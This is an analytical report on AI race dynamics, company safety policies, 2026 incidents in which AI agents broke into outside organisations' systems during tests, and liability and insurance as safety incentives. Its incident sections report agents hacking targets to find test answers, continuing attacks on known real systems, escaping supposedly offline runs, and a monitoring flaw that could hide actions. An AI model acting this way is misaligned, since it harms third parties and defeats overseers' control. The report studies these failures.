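If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel out the expected gain from racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both put the risk at 10% or more. With those numbers, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and the hard part is assuring each side that the other will.

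*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous loss will not slow the race, because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff in the same way and so cancels out when each decides whether to wait. This does not hold in general, because a company's choice may change how likely the catastrophe is. In the two-company example, a company that becomes fast raises the chance of disaster by 14.4 percentage points if its rival is careful, but by only 3.6 points if its rival is already fast. The shared loss therefore gives a company good reason to stay careful while its rival is careful, but only a weak reason once its rival is fast.

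A company that cares only about money also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a disaster bankrupts both companies and the winner loses the prize too. With the same odds as before, a company with a careful rival then profits from being careful only if each company's existing business is worth at least 104, slightly more than the prize. Frontier AI companies may well fall short of that, because much of their value depends on future profits. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending to scale up AI over five years, which the companies can earn back only by outpacing their competitors.

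Managers could lose more than money in a disaster, including their lives, but they act on the risk they believe in. If a disaster counts as a loss of 300 and a company believes that racing carries a 5% risk when the actual risk is 20%, it expects a payoff of 66.8 from racing against a careful rival and 44 from being careful. It will therefore race, and years could pass before any evidence shows that it underestimated the risk.

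### Shorter tests and rewritten policies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the cut "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* linked the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI.

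The timing fits competition as a cause, since OpenAI had fewer close rivals in 2023. But better tools may also have made testing faster, and a model that improves only slightly on the last one needs less testing. OpenAI also hasn't always chosen speed since then. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

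In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. This clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, though it may never use the clause.

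Anthropic made a deeper change to its policy. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

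The policy describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The policy adds that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making the same point to TIME, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

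An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

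The first promise resembles the behavior of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is as careful as its lead allows. The second is how a company should act in a stag hunt. The appendix does not promise to delay when the race is close and rivals' precautions are weak or unknown, which is where the models predict the most pressure to cut safety. Anthropic's July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

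Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, had described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic would therefore have had trouble keeping parts of its old promise even without competitors.

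Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. The company replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that it did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete found that the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised were still missing. The episode does not show that a rival caused Anthropic to drop the promise.

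All this evidence has the same weakness. A company that wants to loosen a policy because it is expensive can blame its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have kept the policy if it had no competitors.

### Anthropic's delay

Companies sometimes delay releases despite competitive pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was completing an investment that valued it at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei postponed the release for further tests. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to postpone painful.

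In November 2026, Anthropic announced a more substantial delay of at least six weeks, moving pre-training, the first stage of training a model, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and now began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. By comparison, Glass.ai's disputed count had found 119 safety staff at the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the decision, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead.

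Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had already led to "costly delays".

This is good evidence that a leading company can put safety ahead of speed, and the company's share price rose on the day of the announcement. But outsiders can't check that training would have started in November. The staff moves are harder to dismiss, because people who leave the teams that train and run models are no longer improving those models.

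The delay is also compatible with the race models. In those models, a leader can slow down, and it loses less by being careful when a rival is careful too, as OpenAI was when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for a law that would also slow his competitors, which suggests he did not expect that Anthropic could wait alone for long.

### The "race to the top"

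In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also improve safety. A company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

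In the two-company example, this would be like adding a reward for care. Suppose a careful company attracted staff and customers worth an extra 25, and a disaster cost each company 60. Against a careful rival, a company would then get 73.8 from being careful and 70.2 from racing. Against a fast rival, it would still get slightly less from being careful (35.2) than from racing (38). A race to the top this strong would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which care is the better choice only if the rival is careful too, so the companies would still have to trust each other.

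Anthropic's best example of companies copying stronger safety promises is its own Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic says its policy encouraged them, and it may have, but the British government was also asking AI companies to publish safety policies in autumn 2023, before its AI Safety Summit. Companies can also copy weaker promises. OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on rivals' behavior ten months before Anthropic did.

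Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the better practices aren't worth the faster race to superintelligence, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

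Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measures the effect. Amodei relies on his memory of recruits and rivals, and he is more likely to remember practices that spread than ones that did not. A proper test would record which practices recruits named and compare how soon those practices appeared at companies that had and had not lost candidates over them. It would also need to check whether the companies put money and staff into the practices, since a rival could satisfy most recruits by publishing a policy.

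## What changes after a visible failure, and does it last?

A visible failure briefly removes the main obstacle to safety spending, because everyone can see a harm that precautions might have prevented. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that its models had broken into other organisations' computers. It is too early to know how long the effect on these companies will last, but there is some evidence from older industries.

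### Four companies in two months

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. They had been taking a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they broke in to find the answers. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect anything suspicious until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

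The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. A contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access open in tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, after a researcher resigned over safety concerns.

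Meta's case became public in early August. The Information reported it from unnamed sources, and Meta said in a statement that Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular. The Wall Street Journal had reported this first, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google said it had not disclosed the break-ins because its safety measures worked. Gemini had stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*.

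### Why the incidents don't rank the companies

These four companies had the four highest scores in the AI Safety Index that same July, from Anthropic's C+ to Meta's D+. Their failures are only weak evidence against the grades, because three of the four had the same contractor and the same kind of fault. Suppose the contractor's mistake gave a careful company's model a 60% chance of breaking into a real system and a careless company's model a 70% chance. An intrusion would then lower an outsider's confidence that a company was careful only from 50% to 46%.

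We also can't conclude that the five lower-graded companies were safer. They may have had no intrusions, or may not have looked for any. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by searching. OpenAI also searched, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's search was a broad review of its models' activity, whereas Anthropic's covered tests of hacking skills. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and a fair comparison would need the same two numbers from every company.

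The companies' behaviour after an intrusion is more informative. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the three incidents. Irregular says it told the relevant companies in late July, so Google waited about seven weeks. During that time, an outsider would have thought Google's record was cleaner than Anthropic's. OpenAI was also slow in one case. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

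The models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, while Gemini stopped in all three cases. A newer Anthropic research model also stopped. This is some evidence about the models, but it comes from only a few runs and relies on each company's own account.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI halted some training for two weeks, shut down the research model involved and restricted access to it. The company said it had "incurred great cost". Experts put the computing used to investigate the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring adds 20% overhead and could cost much more than the investigation over time. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web.

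A month after OpenAI announced these safeguards, they failed to contain another agent. On 20 September, during a training exercise that was supposed to be offline, an agent reached a public chatbot and asked it for help. Mediafax reports that the monitor detected this within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and use of outside tools for its most capable models, a wider halt than in July, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In a statement quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

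Training resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found several more ways out, which the company says it closed. The first round of repairs had therefore left serious gaps. The second halt was slightly shorter than the first, perhaps because the fault was easier to fix or the pressure to restart was greater.

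Outsiders have checked only part of this work. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, without payment, examining how the agents had behaved in July. Redwood Research says their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. In a separate pilot review, the two groups found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches when they published in October.

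Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. By 31 August it had resumed them with a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that the company paused riskier training exercises for several weeks and that some remained paused. Anthropic had asked outside testers to commit to stricter practices. A METR review of the incidents was still only planned. The review METR published on 20 October covered a section of Anthropic's August risk report.

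Some of Anthropic's largest safety efforts came before the July disclosures. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and for about a month it froze changes to its reinforcement learning exercises. It found problems in more than 10% of them. This is good evidence that a company can spend heavily on safety without a public failure. But Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, which is where the failures occurred.

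Anthropic also tried to find out what the spring work had prevented. It trained a model on 80 exercises that models could cheat on, of the kind it normally tries to remove. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This gave Anthropic the comparison group that the Year 2000 dispute lacked. But the experiment exaggerates the benefit of the clean-up, because it used only faulty exercises, and a company that skipped the clean-up would have trained on a mixture of good and faulty ones.

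Google and Meta described fewer changes. Google said it had informed the three companies and worked with Irregular on improving its tests, while Meta said it was investigating. Both emphasised the contractor's role. Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which gives it more reason to check a contractor's work next time.

Many of the most important changes are still promises. In September, OpenAI set a deadline of six business days for reporting simple incidents and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. More complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The deadlines might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did keep an earlier promise by publishing a technical report on that incident on 26 August.

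Less than five months after the first disclosure, nobody can tell which changes will last. Just before it began searching its records, Anthropic measured the share of its research computing that went to safety at 6%, so later figures could show whether that share rose and stayed higher. KTVU reports that Amodei will extend the company's November delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

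### What accidents cost shareholders

A company has a stronger reason to keep its new precautions if the failure was expensive. Share prices roughly measure the expected cost.

Fatal crashes have cost airlines surprisingly little. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a fatal crash reduced the value of an American airline by about 1%, or $4.5 million on average. At $10 million a life, a crash that kills 100 people does $1 billion of harm. Inflation since the 1980s explains only a little of the gap. Insurance covered much of the direct cost, and most passengers kept flying. However, *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that shares fell significantly only when the airline was at fault.

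Chemical companies lose more market value when an accident does more damage. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost 1.3% of their market value on average within two days. Each casualty was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of about $1 billion. These losses partly reflect damaged plants and expected legal costs, but they are large enough to matter to a manager.

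Data breaches are closer to the AI incidents, and the penalty is smaller. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* that share prices fell roughly 0.6% around the announcement of a breach, but within days the effect was indistinguishable from ordinary price movements.

Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when it disclosed its intrusions. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so the incidents did not keep investors away. Investors might have paid more without the incidents, but a single offering can't show whether they would have. The 2026 incidents also did much less visible damage than a plane crash or a refinery explosion, and a worse AI failure could cost far more.

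### When blameless companies pay

Accidents can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. In 2007 the US product safety regulator announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, many of them because of lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) studied that year's Christmas sales in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. Sales of toys for infants and preschool children fell by about a quarter even at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. But a company's recall of one type of toy did not lead to unusual losses on its other types. Parents seem to have avoided certain types of toy more than particular companies.

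This reaction was sensible if buyers couldn't tell which factories were careful, but it weakens the reward for care because a careful manufacturer loses sales along with everyone else. It also gives that manufacturer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

Suppose there are five AI companies, and a serious accident at one costs that company $10 billion and each of the others $2 billion. A precaution costing $150 million a year would reduce the chance of an accident at the first company by one percentage point. That company would save only $100 million in expected losses, so on its own it won't take the precaution. The other four would each save $20 million, bringing the total savings to $180 million, so they have good reason to press the first company to act, or even to cover the $50 million difference.

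Companies lose that reason to police each other if an accident at one sends enough customers to the others. If each of the others gained $3 billion of business and lost $2 billion through shared blame, it would profit from the accident. Even when companies police each other, they count harm to the public only as far as it brings them blame, lost sales or regulation.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

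The best-known system of this kind is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the executives believed that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. INPO inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include staff from other plants. Chief executives attend private meetings where they learn how their plants compare, and a bad grade is embarrassing.

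Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator closed it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and senior executives left. Rees concluded that the industry's self-policing depended on having a government regulator behind it.

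Safety at American reactors improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO was only part of the reason, since the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The chemical industry's programme was much weaker. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years, the programme had no independent inspections and didn't expel members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on more than 3,000 plants to compare the toxic releases of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, and found that members were improving more slowly. A company with a poor record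 could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little.

Responsible Care may still have protected the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. If the programme did protect the industry's reputation, it also reduced the shared blame that gave companies a reason to police each other.

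Later research on Responsible Care is more mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same two economists (2013), estimated that membership cut accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or roughly 70%. One explanation is that self-policing works best on failures people can see, since an explosion embarrasses the whole industry immediately, while neighbours may never notice a gradual increase in pollution.

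AI companies resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are only a few at the frontier, their systems are similar, and the public may blame them all for one company's disaster. But American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. An AI company that opened its training systems to inspectors from a rival would be giving away secrets. Independent inspectors would avoid that problem, but they would lack some of the practical knowledge that makes INPO's teams useful.

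The first collective response to the 2026 incidents looks more like Responsible Care. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, which makes the chips for most AI training, led the creation of an Open Secure AI Alliance. More than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and SpaceX, joined and plan to write security standards for AI agents, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Standards can help, particularly smaller companies without their own security experts. But unless someone inspects the members and can punish them, a careless company has as much reason to join as a careful one.

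### How quickly caution fades

Coal mines provide some of the clearest evidence that a disaster makes other workplaces more careful. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (2015), Gowrisankaran and co-authors studied American mines in the same state as a mine that had just had a disaster. Accident rates at these mines fell by 18% to 80%, depending on the severity of the accidents counted, and productivity fell by about 11%. Managers and regulators could evidently have made the mines safer before, but only by giving up a good deal of coal, and the lost output remains just as visible after memories of the disaster fade.

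Flood insurance shows how long such a reaction can last. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) used records from across the United States and found that the number of policies in flooded communities rose by about 9% after a flood, then steadily fell back over about nine years, though the risk of another flood had not necessarily changed. The number of policies also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as those that had. News coverage can therefore spread caution to places the flood did not reach.

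If companies behaved the same way, occasional disasters would not keep them careful. A company with a 5% yearly chance of disaster has one every 20 years on average. If it adds $100 million to its annual safety budget after each one, then steadily cuts that increase to zero over nine years, it spends about $450 million extra per disaster. That averages $22.5 million a year, less than a quarter of what it thought necessary just after the failure.

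Organisations can forget what they learned from a failure. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that drug makers focused more on safety after a serious error, then gradually shifted back towards innovation, which made another error more likely. NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The board that investigated the *Columbia* disaster found that many of the organisational causes of the *Challenger* disaster had persisted or returned.

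Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer. A failed launch can reveal a specific fault for engineers to fix, and the new design remains in use after people stop worrying. AI companies' repairs may last for the same reason. For example, a network that blocks outside connections by default needs little continued support from managers. But monitoring and human review use computing power and staff time every day, so they are easier to cut when a product team wants those resources.

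Frequent small failures could also keep companies cautious. OpenAI's September incident came before the company had finished dealing with July's, and led to another halt. But if such incidents become routine and do little damage, managers may conclude that they are harmless, as people did in the near-miss experiments.

### Voters and prevention

Governments could make companies keep their precautions after managers lose interest, but elected officials also get little credit for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county votes in US presidential elections with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A government that wants votes will therefore spend too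 much on relief and too little on preparedness.

The finding could hold even if voters are rational. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) used a mathematical model to show that rational voters may be reluctant to reward prevention because they can't easily tell a necessary project from a favour to a politician's friends, whereas they can see that relief goes to people who have suffered. Independent evidence that a preventive project was worthwhile might therefore change some votes, but better memories of past disasters alone would not.

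The political response to the 2026 incidents is difficult to predict from a study of floods and storms. In late September, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted improperly on federal websites, President Donald Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. He thought fears about AI were overblown and cared more about keeping America's lead over China. An AI disaster with many identifiable victims might change that, but the Healy and Malhotra result suggests that helping those victims would win more votes than preventing the next disaster.

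## Can liability and insurance make firms pay for risk before harm occurs?

A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it, even if customers, investors and voters never reward prevention. Liability law creates that expectation by letting victims recover their losses in court. In the spending example near the start, a company that bore only a tenth of the losses from a $100 billion disaster spent $230 million a year on safety. If courts made it pay for all the losses, its own loss would equal society's, and it would spend $460 million a year, the best amount for society.

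The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, pointed out that liability works badly when companies escape lawsuits or can't pay for all the harm they cause. For liability to work well, victims have to trace the harm to a company and sue, and the company needs enough money to pay them.

### Tracing, suing and paying

Some AI harms are easy to trace. According to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*, a Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely reported a state lawsuit against the company. Customers who had seen the summary cancelled their contracts. Intrusions by AI agents are harder to trace because the victim may not notice them or may not know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first whose agents had broken in.

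*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that courts traditionally hold a company liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. Suppose a criminal used an AI model to commit a fraud, but nobody can tell whose model it was, and three companies have 40%, 35% and 25% of the market. None of them reaches 50%, so none pays. Courts have sometimes made each company pay in proportion to its likely responsibility instead. But if they judge this by market share alone, the company with 40% of the market pays 40% of the loss even if its safeguards stop nearly all such frauds.

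Liability also depends on victims finding it worthwhile to sue. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident causes losses of 100 and a suit costs the victim 200. The injurer could cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1% by spending 1, but has no reason to because the victim won't sue. When some victims don't sue, courts could compensate by raising damages in the cases they hear. If only one victim in four sues, quadrupling the damages makes the company's expected payment equal to the harm.

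Governments can also sue on behalf of people who wouldn't. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also accuse it of creating a public nuisance, and that Florida had sued in June. The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants limits on self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

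Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's reply that it had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them. The states still have to prove their allegations, most of which concern conversations with users. Such conversations leave a transcript and often an identifiable victim. But Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the suits also mention agents that hacked into other companies, and argue that such risks were foreseeable. A ruling for the states on foreseeability would give AI companies a financial reason to prevent escapes that have so far done little visible damage.

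A company that loses in court may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it caused. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic to the United States. Anthropic, worth about $1.4 trillion, could on paper cover damage on the scale of Katrina's, though its shares would probably collapse if it caused such a disaster. A pandemic as costly as Covid-19 would cost about eleven times what the company is worth.

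With the risk curve from the spending example, the risk a company leaves in place is inversely proportional to what it can lose. A company that can pay only an eleventh of the harm therefore leaves eleven times the best level of risk. A start-up worth $10 billion that could cause the same $16 trillion disaster would leave 1,600 times the best level. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is the central problem. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

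### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to the law on blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, a company pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court.

Either rule can produce the right amount of safety spending. Suppose a court sets the standard at $460 million a year. A company that spends this much owes nothing after a disaster, while one that spends less may owe $100 billion, so meeting the standard is cheaper.

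A negligence rule can even work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Under strict liability, a company worth $37 billion would spend about $360 million on safety and bear an expected loss of about $100 million, for a total of $460 million. Under negligence, it would be just willing to meet a standard that required $460 million of safety spending, because it would then owe nothing. A poorer company would find it cheaper to be negligent.

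Negligence law doesn't make careful companies pay for the risk that remains. In the example, a company that spends $460 million on safety still has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the AI system earns $500 million a year before safety costs, the company makes $40 million, but society loses $60 million once the expected loss is included. Strict liability would make the company bear the expected loss, so it would drop the project. Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that under negligence, American courts don't count not building the system as a precaution the company should have taken.

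Victims would also struggle to prove negligence, because they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Strict liability removes this requirement. Weil thinks courts could apply it to some AI systems under the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, or state legislatures could require it. The main drawback is that strict liability might discourage useful systems, since a company would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

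### Safety records as evidence

A negligence rule rewards a company for documenting its care with test results and signed reviews that could win a case, because a court can judge only what it can observe. Shavell's example of care that courts can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. The equivalent at an AI company might be how closely a reviewer reads a monitor's alerts. A court can easily check that someone closed each alert, but not whether that person thought about it. A company worried about lawsuits will therefore tend to spend too much on documentation and too little on careful review.

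A company may also take more care than the law requires. Shavell shows that if courts sometimes underestimate how careful a company was, it can gain by exceeding the legal standard to leave a margin for error. Some extra testing and paperwork would then protect the company more than the public.

But safety records can also help people suing the company. A memo warning that a safeguard might fail is useful to engineers, but it is also evidence that the company knew of the risk. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026) summarises advice from Haven and the law firm Reed Smith on investigating workplace accidents. They recommend treating routine safety work as ordinary business records. After a severe incident, however, they recommend that lawyers direct the investigation, restrict access to it and share the findings with as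 few people as possible, to help keep the findings out of court.

Haven sells safety technology and has an interest in making the legal risks sound serious, but its advice is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit. It also makes accidents harder to learn from, because the engineers who most need the findings may never see them, and other companies almost certainly won't. Strict liability would weaken this incentive for secrecy but not remove it. The company would owe compensation whatever its memos contained, but evidence that managers knew about a danger could still expose it to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a company was reckless or malicious.

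### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can turn the cost of a rare disaster into a yearly bill. Suppose a disaster would cost a company $10 billion and the insurer charges the expected loss. A careful company with a 1% yearly risk pays $100 million a year, and a careless one with a 5% risk pays $500 million. The careful company's premium is $400 million lower every year, whether or not a disaster happens, and managers can see the saving in their budget.

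A premium also makes companies pay for the risk of a disaster they couldn't afford. Shavell makes the same point about a tax equal to the expected harm. If a company with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, it couldn't pay for the damage but could pay the $10,000 tax in advance.

All this depends on the insurer knowing how careful each company is. If it can't tell, and half of its customers are careful, it has to charge everyone $300 million. Being careless then doesn't raise a company's premium, and the insurer pays for the disaster, so a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers can limit this problem, known as moral hazard, by making the company pay part of any loss.

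Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause also have little reason to buy enough insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of insurance. Most of the premium pays for $90,000 of losses that victims would otherwise bear. Texas dealt with this by making insurance compulsory.

### Oil and gas producers in Texas

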